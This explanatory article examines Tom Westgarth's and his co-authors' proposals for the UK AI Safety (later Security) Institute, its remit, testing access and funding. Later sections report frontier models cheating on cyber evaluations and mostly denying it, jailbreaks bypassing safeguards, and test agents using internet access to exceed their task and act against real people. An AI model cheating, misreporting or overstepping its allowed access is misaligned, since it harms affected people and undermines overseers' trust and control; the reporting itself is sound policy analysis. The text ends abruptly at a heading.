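# Tom Westgarth's Views on the Mission and Funding of the UK AI Safety Institute

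## Who is Tom Westgarth, and which public body is he writing about?

Tom Westgarth is a British technology policy specialist. He worked at the Tony Blair Institute, the policy organisation that the former Labour prime minister founded, and in the British government's Sovereign AI Unit, before joining Fractile, which designs AI chips. He has written about the public body now called the AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. It started in April 2023 and has had four names.

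Westgarth's fullest statement on the subject is *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023), a joint report on which he is one of four named authors. It sets out a plan for British AI policy and has a foreword by Tony Blair and William Hague, a former leader of the Conservative Party. The report came out on 13 June 2023, when the body was about two months old and had no announced chair, so it assesses the plan for the body, and much of it concerns what should come next.

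### Career and interests

Westgarth probably left university in about 2020, since Westgarth (2023) described himself as "only three years out of uni" in *AI Policy Proposals from Tony Blair and William Hague*, a post on the discussion site Progress Forum. One of his early jobs was at Oxford Insights, a consultancy that advises governments on technology, according to an undated biography from his X account that survives on upcarta, a site that collects people's recommendations.

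By early 2023 he was working on papers for the Tony Blair Institute. Blair and Hague published the first of their joint reports on science and technology that February, and Westgarth introduced it to Progress Forum readers as "our report". ICTlogy's online bibliography entry *Westgarth, Tom* credits him and two co-authors with *Governing in the Age of AI*, which the institute published in May 2024.

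He was also active in TxP, a network for people who work in technology and policy. In March 2024, he and Andrew Bennett wrote in Westgarth's Substack newsletter, *Future 2.0*, about winning a grant from Emergent Ventures, an American programme, to run the TxP Progress Prize.

The first sign of his government work is in the same newsletter. On 13 January 2025, the day the government published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, he asked for people to help with "AI for Science and UK Sovereign AI". The Sovereign AI Unit grew out of that plan. In the plan's one-year review, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, wrote that the unit would use its funding to help British AI companies grow "in critical parts of the value chain". The exact dates of Westgarth's time in the unit and his move to Fractile are unclear.

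Fractile is developing AI chips. According to Cullen (2026), in *UK100 Start-Ups*, Walter Goodwin founded the company in London in 2022 to build a chip for inference, the stage at which a trained model answers requests. BTW Media found evidence that Fractile had pledged £100 million over three years and planned to open a systems facility in Bristol, but found no public shipment figures or independent performance tests.

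Westgarth's employer therefore has a direct commercial interest in UK policy on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. As a British chip company, it stands to gain if the government buys more compute or prefers British hardware. He has also moved from a unit that funds British AI companies to a British AI company. He wrote the 2023 report before he held either job, so this cannot have influenced it, but it does bear on anything he says about compute now.

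### Four names in two years

The UK government launched the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. A government press release of 18 June 2023, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, defines a foundation model as a general-purpose AI system trained on a massive data set that people can apply to tasks across the economy, and gives the models behind ChatGPT, Google Bard and Claude as examples. At this stage, the Taskforce was meant both to take advantage of such systems, partly by building up British capability in them, and to make them safer and more reliable.

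The government appointed Ian Hogarth as chair five days after the joint report. Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018. As a condition of the job, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models. He would report to both the prime minister, then Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary. The government modelled the new body on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce, whose chair had delegated authority to make decisions quickly. In the near term, the new body would do safety research ahead of an international AI safety summit that Britain would host that autumn. AI companies had already promised the new body early or priority access to their models.

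On 7 September 2023 the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, a small and changing subset of foundation models. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's *first progress report* (2023), Hogarth said the name had changed because these models might pose the gravest risks. A system that approaches human ability at writing software could add to cybersecurity threats, and one that gets better at modelling biology could add to biological threats. He wanted a neutral third party to test for such risks so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". He described the mission as assembling a research team able to evaluate risk at the frontier, and no longer included building British capability in foundation models.

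Hogarth's report also has a telling figure about the civil service. DSIT employed roughly 1,500 people when he arrived in June, and exactly one of them was a frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join. In the forum post that same month, Westgarth had complained that "Whitehall generalists" were handling highly technical AI questions. On the numbers, at least, he was right. Eleven weeks later Hogarth could count more than 50 years of collective frontier experience among his researchers. (Adding up people's years is a generous way to measure a team, and Hogarth hedged it with an "if".)

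The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the summit. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives the mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The argument for a permanent state body was that companies did their own safety testing to no common standard and outsiders could not verify the results, that tests touching on national security needed secret knowledge only governments held, and that ministers could not write sensible rules for a technology they did not understand. The Institute would test models, do basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and researchers.

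Its central tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or of how well its safeguards hold. The government named four early subjects:

- dual-use capabilities, such as whether a model makes it meaningfully easier for someone to mount a cyberattack or acquire a weapon;
- effects on society, including manipulation, threats to privacy and biased outputs;
- the strength of safeguards, which testers probe by attacking either a whole system or a single protective component;
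- loss of control, meaning abilities such as deceiving human operators or copying itself without help.

A good result on such a test is weaker evidence than a bad one, because the testers may have failed to draw out what the model can do. The government acknowledged from the start that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's capabilities, and said the Institute would not certify any system as "safe", decide on releases or act as a regulator. In 2026, for example, the American company Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release. The Institute was the only non-American body with access to assess the model's safety, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, and within a week it warned in a published evaluation that the model could break into previously secure critical infrastructure.

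The government last changed the Institute's name on 14 February 2025, when it replaced "Safety" with "Security". Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* quoted the government's press release that day. The release said the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The Institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

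Some in the field disliked this. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus", arguing that safety covers harm in general while security implies an adversary. The worry is partly right, since the government did stop focusing on biased outputs and systemic discrimination, which were on the 2023 list of things to test. But in mid-2026 the AI Security Institute still listed research areas concerned with harms that need no human attacker, including alignment (whether systems reliably behave as intended), the control of systems that do not, and AI's influence on people's views.

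### What Westgarth has put his name to

The joint report lists its authors alphabetically, as Benedict Macon-Cooney, James Phillips, Luke Stanley and Tom Westgarth, so the order doesn't show who drafted what. It also names seven contributors, and its title page presents it as a joint report by Blair and Hague. Only about six of its roughly forty pages discuss the Taskforce and Sentinel, the national laboratory that the authors wanted alongside it. The report also covers public procurement, data, deepfakes and the labour market, among other subjects.

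The forum post is more personal. It appeared on the day of the report, and the Progress Forum index lists it under the username "tomwestgarth". The writer says he worked on the earlier Blair–Hague paper, which fits, and there is no real doubt that he is Westgarth. Much of the post lists recommendations from the report, but he adds some paragraphs of his own that are blunter than the official text. He wrote that the bodies advising government on AI had "completely missed" the breakthroughs in transformers (the network design behind today's language models) and in language models. He thought more money and better policies "will only go so far". He warned that Britain risked going backwards if the "usual suspects" decided who got funding for models and compute, and if the key AI bodies did not report directly to the prime minister. He half-apologised for echoing the American military strategist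 John Boyd's maxim "people, ideas, machines, in that order", which Dominic Cummings, a former Downing Street adviser, had made familiar in Westminster.

A position in the joint report belongs to all four authors. Westgarth presumably agreed with it, since he signed the report and then promoted it, but we can't tell whether the idea was his or how strongly he held it. The list in the forum post also counts as joint, because he was summarising. Only what he wrote in his own voice, in the rest of that post or on his own accounts, is his alone. Papers that the Tony Blair Institute published without his name on them are not evidence of his views.

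The forum post describes Sentinel as a "research laboratory and regulator", while the joint report makes a more cautious proposal for a laboratory that would aim to become the "brain" for a regulator.

Beyond these two texts, little is on record. On 4 May 2023, in a thread preserved by upcarta, Westgarth welcomed a paper on AI policy by Onward, another British think tank, and named alignment and compute among the areas that needed policymakers' attention. He was therefore interested in AI safety shortly before the joint report, though the thread does not comment on the Taskforce. The dozen posts he published in his newsletter between December 2023 and April 2025 range from Singapore to careers in public policy, and none has a title about the Institute, its budget or its change of name. The renaming came between posts, after the January call for help with the government's AI plan, and he has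 no known comment on it elsewhere.

His only direct remark about the Institute's work is a short Bluesky post from August 2025 praising what Jade Leung had done there. Leung, who had earlier led the governance team at OpenAI, became the Institute's chief technology officer in early 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. He praised her after she was appointed AI adviser to the prime minister, a role she took on while keeping her job at the Institute. The remark fits his argument of two years earlier that technical people should be close to the top of government. It is very weak evidence of his views on the Institute's remit or funding, because he could praise Leung on her promotion without holding any particular view on either.

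## What did he and his co-authors want the body to do, and how should it deal with AI companies?

Westgarth's views on the Taskforce's remit have to be taken from the joint report, in which Macon-Cooney and colleagues advised the government not to fix that remit too early. They wanted the Taskforce to start by exploring where it could add value. It would then choose its focus areas, ask the prime minister to approve them, and pursue them in a more directed way. It could invest even during the exploratory phase, and in the second phase it would keep some of its budget for spotting new opportunities. Macon-Cooney and colleagues left open what it might spend the money on, but mentioned recruitment, research programmes, laboratories, semiconductors, and AI tools that the public sector could test and buy.

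The government had modelled the body on the Vaccine Taskforce, a comparison that Westgarth and his co-authors thought was partly right. Both bodies had to move fast, prepare for a very uncertain future and work closely with companies. But the vaccine team had a simple mission, to "procure vaccines as soon as possible". Nobody could write an equivalent for AI in 2023, and the co-authors feared that a precise mission would lock in the assumptions of the time. The vaccine team had also dealt mainly with laboratories and drug companies, so it had little need to work with most of Whitehall. An AI body would need to work with departments across government. Westgarth and his co-authors admitted that this would be hard, and they made it harder by also asking for the body to be shielded from normal Whitehall processes.

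They gave the Taskforce two objectives: to drive the creation of "safe, democratic AI", and to promote research into AI and its use in the real world for the public good. They never quite define "democratic", but their argument makes the meaning fairly clear. They argue that competition stops companies from putting safety first, that the companies controlling advanced AI could end up more powerful than the state, and that a government can't regulate what it doesn't understand. The state therefore needs its own expertise, under democratic control, as a counterweight.

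In the end there was hardly an exploratory phase. Within three months of his appointment, Hogarth had settled on evaluating the risks of frontier models, and the mission no longer included the second objective. By the standards of Westgarth and his co-authors, that was too soon. It isn't obvious that it did any harm, though, since a narrow technical job was probably easier to recruit for and gave the team something to show at the November summit.

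### What Sentinel was for

Westgarth and his co-authors wanted Sentinel, a proposed elite public laboratory with its own premises, to do the longer-term work. It would replace the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, which they thought had failed to keep Britain at the cutting edge.

Sentinel's first objective was to develop ways to interrogate advanced AI systems, interpret what goes on inside them, and control and contain them. Some evaluations already existed in 2023, but Sentinel would have to work out which were right, invent others, and decide which to keep private. The reason to keep a test private is that developers train models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, so public test questions can end up in the next model's training data. That model may then pass because it was trained on the questions. But outside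 researchers can't check a private test.

The second objective was to keep the state's understanding of AI close to the frontier, so that Britain and its partners had a source of advice they could trust. Sentinel might, for example, judge when "super-intelligent" capabilities were likely to be less than two years away and help coordinate a slowdown.

Westgarth and his co-authors wanted the body to study frontier AI without advancing it, unless safety improved to match. They don't explain why, but the reason follows from what they say about competition, since a state laboratory that raced to build stronger models would be one more competitor.

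The third objective was to find alternatives to large language models. Companies were concentrating on these models because they could sell them, but the authors worried that the models were open to misuse. They wanted the state to fund other approaches, especially algorithms whose workings people could follow and which might offer similar capabilities if scaled up. This is in tension with the rule about not advancing the frontier. A more interpretable system can only replace a language model if it is about as capable, and the only way to find out is to build a big one. The exception for safety improvements allows this work, but Sentinel would have to judge whether its own invention is safe enough to justify the extra power.

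### "Regulation is research"

The joint report argued that "regulation is research; research is regulation." Regulators can usually write a standard because engineers already know how the product fails. In AI, there was no theory from which to derive a safe limit, and people kept discovering new abilities in models that were already on sale. A regulator therefore can't know what to require until someone has done the research, and the decisions it faces determine which research is worth doing. Westgarth and his co-authors concluded that Sentinel should advise on regulation while it did its research, and that Britain should set up an AI regulator "in tandem" with it in the medium term. They also wanted lawyers, economists and philosophers on the staff, because they did not expect all the answers to be technical.

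The argument works well for tests but less well for powers. Experiments can test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, but they can't settle whether its maker may release it anyway, which is a question of law and politics.

British governments have given the Institute research work and left regulation to other bodies. In October 2025 a peer asked whether the Institute would get binding regulatory functions. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records the reply of the minister, Baroness Lloyd, that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. In April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, similarly said that the Institute's role was to build an evidence base to inform government decisions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So the Institute advises, as Sentinel would have done, but no dedicated AI regulator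 works alongside it.

### Access to models, and exchanges of staff

Sentinel could not interrogate models that it could not get hold of. Macon-Cooney and colleagues listed several ways to obtain them, running roughly from soft to hard:

- companies could pledge to hand over their models' code and other details;
- the state could offer incentives, such as public data on which companies could train new models;
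- the pledge could become a legal requirement if the approach won international support, and international legislation could make membership of Sentinel compulsory for companies above a certain size;
- companies could have to pass through Sentinel's evaluations before selling models above some level of capability to the governments taking part.

The last of these relies on the state's power as a customer. It would make testing a condition of a valuable set of contracts, though a company could still release an untested model to everyone else. The legal duties all depend on other countries. Westgarth and his co-authors don't explain this caution, but the likely reason is that a company might keep its products out of a medium-sized country that acted alone.

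They were more relaxed about exchanging staff with AI companies. They proposed a "tour-of-duty" programme, in which technical experts and executives from industry would spend a year in the Taskforce or elsewhere in government, while AI companies took in senior officials. Most of the expertise was in the companies, so this was a quick way to get it. The danger is regulatory capture, where an overseer comes to serve the firms it oversees. An engineer who expects to return to an AI company after a year has a reason to treat it leniently.

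Westgarth and his co-authors saw the problem and asked for a code of conduct, but all they said about its contents was that it must not be onerous. "Months-long processes and extensive paperwork trails are the enemy," they wrote. This is too little detail, especially since they argue a page later that the state needs its own frontier researchers so that it can get advice free of conflicts of interest. A ban on staff working on their former employer's models, or a waiting period before they went back, would have required little paperwork.

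The Institute has recruited people from AI companies, including Jade Leung, but as permanent staff, which reduces but does not remove their incentive to please a future employer. The secondments it announced in its AI Security Institute progress report of May 2024 were with its Canadian counterpart, which poses little risk of capture.

### What the Institute has tested and found

The Institute says it tests leading systems before and after launch. It also reports "privileged access" to how companies develop their models, which helps it support their safety decisions. This is close to what Westgarth and his co-authors hoped voluntary pledges would provide, although it falls short of a general right to inspect code.

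The institute published its first results in May 2024, after testing publicly available models the previous month. The tests covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously. The institute said that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, got past the safeguards. In some areas the models could supply knowledge with both harmful and beneficial uses, and in others they performed poorly. By then, the government had announced only one pre-release test of a frontier model.

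The Institute's work has since come to centre on testing before release. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the Institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities this way and call it "highly effective".

The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Because anyone can download and run open-weight models, the gap is roughly how much warning a government has. If a closed model shows a dangerous new skill in January, an open-weight model may well have it by the summer, and no access agreement with an American company will prevent that.

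In July 2026 the Institute reported that all five frontier models it had tested for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most would not admit it when asked. This complicates the case for private evaluations, because keeping the questions secret stops a model from seeing them in advance but not from breaking the rules during the test. Testers also have to check how the model got its answer.

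That August, the Institute disclosed a more serious problem. During one of its cyber tests, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) had acted against real people. Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) reports that the agents came from Anthropic and OpenAI. The testers had given them internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to go beyond their task. The Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. It then tightened the controls on internet access, began to monitor tests in real time, and reassessed how it designed them, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). On 1 October it said that it could resume most of its evaluations.

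The joint report had anticipated this risk. It listed high information security among four conditions without which Sentinel would probably fail, both to stop dangerous models from leaking to hostile actors and to contain dangerous systems. The Institute fell short on containment in this case, but it published an account of the failure, which makes it easier for other testers to avoid the same one.

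The Institute generally publishes some of its work and keeps some private, much as Westgarth and his co-authors wanted Sentinel to do. It releases headline results, some full studies (including one in the journal *Science* on how AI models persuade people) and much of its software, including Inspect, a free tool for running evaluations that several other national institutes now use. It keeps certain details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*.

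It also gives ministers the kind of advice that Sentinel was supposed to give. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day. The Institute told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

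Members of Parliament have found it harder to get the Institute's attention. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the Institute had only that week confirmed a request to meet made almost two months earlier. The episode is small but awkward for a body whose main justification is that, unlike companies, it answers to the public.

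Sentinel's third objective has no obvious counterpart at the Institute. The Institute works on making advanced AI safer, but it mostly studies companies' models and doesn't appear to be trying to invent a replacement for them.

### The dispute over voluntary testing

The Institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Its access depends on promises that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic made around the 2023 summit, and people were arguing about those promises within six months.

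The most thorough early criticism came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies the effects of data and AI on society. Its researchers had interviewed dozens of specialists. *Safety first* (2024) cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give the requested access to their latest models before release. Testers who did get access could usually only send prompts to the model and read the replies, without seeing the training data, which was much less than the "codes and other details" of the joint report.

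A committee of MPs found much the same that year. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused. Hogarth wrote in May 2024 of "real engagement" from the leading companies. That may well have been true, but a company can engage without handing anything over.

The Ada Lovelace Institute also doubted how much the tests could prove. Developers can game them by training on the test questions, or change a model after the test so that the public uses a different version from the one the AI Safety Institute examined. A model's safety also depends partly on the product built around it and the people who use it, which a laboratory test can't capture. But Andrew Strait, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, said that current methods "can provide useful insights", in a comment carried by IT Pro's *AI safety tests inadequate,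 says Ada Lovelace Institute*. He also warned of a lack of robust standards.

It proposed a law that would let the Institute and other regulators demand models, training data and documents, and block a release that looked too dangerous, much as medicines regulators can refuse to approve a drug. It went further than Westgarth and his co-authors, who never proposed letting Sentinel veto a public release. It also disagreed with them about Britain acting alone. It thought Britain could impose the access rules by itself, as a condition of entry to a market of nearly 70 million people, but it preferred to act with the United States and the European Union.

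By August 2025 it was asking the more basic question of who decides what "safe AI" means. This was one of five tests it set out for a planned AI bill, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). The question follows from its 2024 complaint that evaluators found existing tests better suited to companies' interests than to the public's. Compulsory access would not help much if the companies still set the standard.

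The case for cooperation is that it has given Britain early access to frontier models, which almost no other country has. Narayan called this access "really, really unique" and said that only the United States shared it, according to IT Pro's *Reports*, which cited an interview with Reuters. He did not rule out compulsory testing, but he did not want to obsess over the mechanism. One sensible argument for cooperation is that a company that trusts its tester may explain how it built a model and fix what the tester finds, whereas under a legal duty it may hand over only what the law lists.

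The Tony Blair Institute later argued, in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, that the AI Safety Institute should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as an independent technical body. The think tank favoured a narrow law that builds on the voluntary commitments and leaves the technical details to expert authorities. This is not evidence of Westgarth's own view, but it is fairly consistent with the joint report, which proposed that Sentinel advise a British regulator set up alongside it.

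The voluntary system came under severe strain in early September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the Institute. It was the first time the company had bypassed the British testers, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. This may be compatible with the Ada Lovelace Institute's account, which did not name the three holdouts of 2024. The AI Security Institute did test OpenAI's new model, Astra, at about the same time.

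On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two GPT-6 models. The White House had asked both companies to withhold the models from the Institute until American agencies had finished reviewing them, according to a Politico article cited in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). Officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before anyone shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind, a reversal covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

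Seventeen days is a long time when the point is to test a model before its release. But the episode doesn't clearly prove the critics right. A British law would have dealt with the refusals of 2024, when the companies themselves were reluctant. In September 2026 the obstacle was the companies' own government, and a British legal duty would have left them facing contradictory demands from two states. The joint report tied legal duties to international agreement, which looks prudent here, though it offered no alternative if the agreement never came.

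Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the Institute should rely less on early access. Among other things, they want it to help set the requirements for British firms that evaluate AI for critical national infrastructure, so that government contracts create demand for independent testing. This resembles the joint report's proposal for tests before sale to governments. Both proposals give the state leverage through its purchases, which Britain can decide for itself.

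## How much money and independence did they think it needed?

Westgarth and his co-authors thought the government had given the Taskforce too little money. They compared its funding with that of DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory. Macon-Cooney and colleagues put DeepMind's budget at about £1 billion a year before it merged with Google's other main AI team in 2023. The Taskforce had £100 million, about a tenth of that.

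This compares DeepMind's annual budget of £1 billion with the Taskforce's £100 million, which was "initial start-up funding" with no stated period, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. If the Taskforce had to make it last two years, it had a twentieth of DeepMind's budget. If ministers topped it up within months, the gap was smaller than it looked. The two bodies also did different work. DeepMind presumably spent most of its money on salaries and compute, and training its own models took much more compute than testing other people's models does.

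An annual figure makes a fairer comparison. The co-authors estimated that the British government invested £200 to £300 million a year in AI, just over 1 per cent of its research budget, though they admitted that comprehensive figures were hard to find. On that estimate, the government was spending less than a third as much on AI as one laboratory.

They never said how much the Taskforce should get, only that ministers should urgently review its funding. For Sentinel, they gave DeepMind's budget as a reference point for working at the cutting edge. They wrote that it was "better not to fund something at all" than to fund it too little for it to be globally relevant.

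They don't explain why a small laboratory would be worse than none. It might tie up scarce researchers, or let ministers believe they had dealt with the problem. But two pages earlier the co-authors had credited Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and EleutherAI, a group that develops open-source models, with a lot of progress on relatively low budgets. The claim makes most sense for a laboratory that has to train very large models, since it couldn't train a frontier model with half the necessary compute. Sentinel might have had to train such models in its search for safer alternatives to language models, but the Taskforce didn't need to because its role was testing.

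### Where the money would come from

The co-authors wrote that Britain had to find extra resources "on the scale of HS2", the high-speed railway, or of the Labour Party's planned green investment fund. HS2 costs tens of billions of pounds, so this was far more than any laboratory could use. It would have paid for decades of investment across all of science and technology, with a large share for AI. They wanted to take the money from other major spending commitments so that the national debt would not jump.

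They didn't say which projects should lose out, which is the hard part. Governments also sign contracts they can't easily leave. The National Audit Office (2025) reported that DSIT alone had committed £21.7 billion to long-term contracts it could not cancel, or 34 per cent of its allocation for the four years to 2028–29. The joint report had warned that officials often accept longer contracts to save money, and that this was a bad bargain when technology was changing so fast.

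A smaller sum would come from the Alan Turing Institute. The co-authors wanted to wind down its AI work, give the money to Sentinel and leave the Turing to concentrate on digital twins, which are computer models that mirror a real object or system. They did not say how much this would raise. They also did not think a lack of money fully explained the Turing's record. They wanted a new body because they thought modern AI required more changes of staff than the Turing could manage. Seven weeks before this proposal, the Turing's chair, Doug Gurr, had welcomed the Taskforce in the government's press release.

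The co-authors' largest precise request was for a different organisation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research with unusual legal and financial freedom. They wanted it to get at least £2 billion a year over the next parliament. Its first budget was £800 million over five years, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025), so they were asking for more than twelve times its annual average. They didn't want to reserve any of this for AI, because ARIA's value lay in choosing its own programmes, but they thought its leaders were very likely to choose AI anyway. They also conceded that ARIA would underspend in its early years, so £2 billion a year looks like a lot for it to spend.

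### The freedoms they asked for

Westgarth warned about the "usual suspects" in his forum post, which suggests that he cared at least as much about who controlled the money as about the amount. The warning is the closest he has come to a personal view on the funding of the body that became the Institute.

To address that worry, the joint report recommended that the chair of the Taskforce answer directly to the prime minister, so that the Taskforce could move quickly and have backing when it needed help from other departments. The government already planned for the Taskforce to answer to both the prime minister and the technology secretary, so in practice the recommendation was to remove the technology secretary from the reporting line.

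They also wanted strong protection from the Treasury. Before a department spends a large sum, it normally has to write a business case that sets out the costs, expected benefits and alternatives. Macon-Cooney and colleagues objected that this process depends on "knowing ahead of time what a research endeavour will discover and deliver".

Westgarth and his co-authors thought the Taskforce should be able to build its own team instead of inheriting existing units, since most people who understood frontier AI worked for companies. Sentinel would need similar freedom to hire, modelled on ARIA's legislation. They also thought it would need a technical expert in charge, such as the leader of a frontier company's laboratory, and that the government should change the law if necessary to stop bureaucracy from hindering that person. They expected a "business-as-usual public lab" to fail as others had.

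### What the Institute received

DSIT (2025) published planned budgets for the Institute and for ARIA, in millions of pounds:

| Financial year | AI Security Institute | ARIA |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2025/26 | 66 | 184 |
| 2026/27 | 60 | 220 |
| 2027/28 | 60 | 300 |
| 2028/29 | 60 | 300 |
| 2029/30 | 60 | 400 |

Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the government's 2025 settlement gave the AI Safety Institute £240 million over four years, or £60 million a year. DSIT described this as enough "to maintain current operations", but it is less than the £66 million the Institute had for 2025/26, and inflation will reduce its value each year. The settlement probably brought little new money. The Tony Blair Institute had already written in 2024 that the government had allocated the AI Safety Institute £400 million to the end of the decade. The £100 million of start-up funding, the £66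 million for 2025/26 and the £240 million add up to £406 million.

ARIA did better, but by 2029/30 it will still have only a fifth of the £2 billion a year that the co-authors wanted.

On 24 October 2026, the chancellor, John Healey, promised the Institute an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). It is unclear what period the money covers. If the Institute spends it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it will have about £100 million a year in total. That would match the original start-up sum every year, but would still be only a tenth of DeepMind's old budget.

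The Institute's cash budget understates its resources, though. It reports priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute in Britain's public supercomputing programme, whereas DeepMind had to pay for compute out of its £1 billion. The £1.5 billion is the value of a programme that other researchers also use, so it isn't an annual allowance. The Institute also says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers.

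In October 2026 the AI minister said in a speech that the institute had "over a hundred" technical staff (Narayan 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). It pays less than the private sector. The AI Security Institute's job advertisement, *Director AISI*, offered between £100,000 and £162,500 to run the whole organisation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri nevertheless credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government.

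Flexible hiring probably helped. Departments must normally fill civil service jobs through fair and open competition. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the Institute took its hiring difficulty to the Commission, which regulates civil service appointments, in 2024 because the people it wanted were among the most heavily recruited in their fields. In April 2025 the Institute's heads of testing and alignment got their jobs under exceptions to the usual rules (Civil Service Commission, 2025). The head of testing, Vicky Langstone, was appointed temporarily for 24 months. The department has to report such appointments to the Commission, which publishes them every six months. The exceptions gave the Institute much of the freedom that Westgarth and his co-authors had requested, without a new law.

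They got about half of what they wanted on leadership. Between them, the chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). But neither Hogarth, the chair, nor the interim director earlier in 2026 had led a frontier laboratory. Hogarth is an investor, and the interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ.

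The Institute does not appear to have ever received a general exemption from Treasury business cases. Like many other public bodies, it has received its money through a department's research budget. That department, DSIT, promised in 2025 to manage the budget more flexibly by moving money between years and cutting programmes that weren't working. This helps with delays but leaves the department in control.

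The Institute is plainly relevant, though by the co-authors' standard a body with £60 to £66 million a year should not have been. It has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that ten other countries have set up similar organisations, often with British help. A modest budget was enough for this because companies had already paid to build the models. The Institute's main weakness has been that it needs other people's permission to test, and a larger budget would not have prevented the 17-day interruption in September. The Institute hasn't tried to produce safer alternatives to language models, so it is still unknown whether a small budget would be enough for that too.

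### Close to the prime minister or at arm's length?

The Tony Blair Institute asked for a different kind of independence in its September 2024 paper on AI legislation. Westgarth did not co-write the paper, but its six authors thank him and Guy Ward-Jackson for their research. According to an editor's note, even co-authorship doesn't imply agreement with every point, so we can infer very little from the thanks about what Westgarth thought.

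Westgarth and his co-authors wanted Parliament to establish the AI Safety Institute in law as an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but don't run day to day. They thought it needed "operational freedom and limited political control" to have a productive relationship with industry. They cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was supposed to become independent but never did, and which they thought became less effective as a result. They also wanted the AI Safety Institute to publish more about its funding and spending. The government had given existing regulators only £10 million to build their AI skills, a fortieth of the AI Safety Institute's allocation. Westgarth and his co-authors suggested looking at whether companies should help pay for testing, as they do in many other regulated industries.

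The 2023 report proposed freeing the Taskforce from the Treasury and the departments while tying it closely to the prime minister. That arrangement gives a body speed and influence for as long as the prime minister is interested. An arm's-length body has less influence in Downing Street, but can more easily survive a change of leader or publish something ministers dislike. Surviving a change of leader is a practical concern because Britain has had three prime ministers since the joint report came out.

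The government has since moved the Institute closer to the centre of government. On 24 July 2026 it created the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, a new body despite the familiar name, and announced that responsibility for the Institute would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Its chair, the former government chief scientific adviser Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The Taskforce itself reports to the cabinet secretary and the AI minister, who now attends Cabinet. Its job is to direct the government's AI strategy, improve public services and promote growth.

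This looks a lot like what Westgarth and his co-authors had asked for in 2023, including the use of the Vaccine Taskforce as a model. The argument about powers has also started again. In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, Coleman and Lawrence say the new body should have a ring-fenced budget, fast approval from ministers and permission to spend under uncertainty. Ollie Ilott, one of the Institute's founding directors, now runs the new Taskforce.

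### Why ordinary spending controls might be worth keeping

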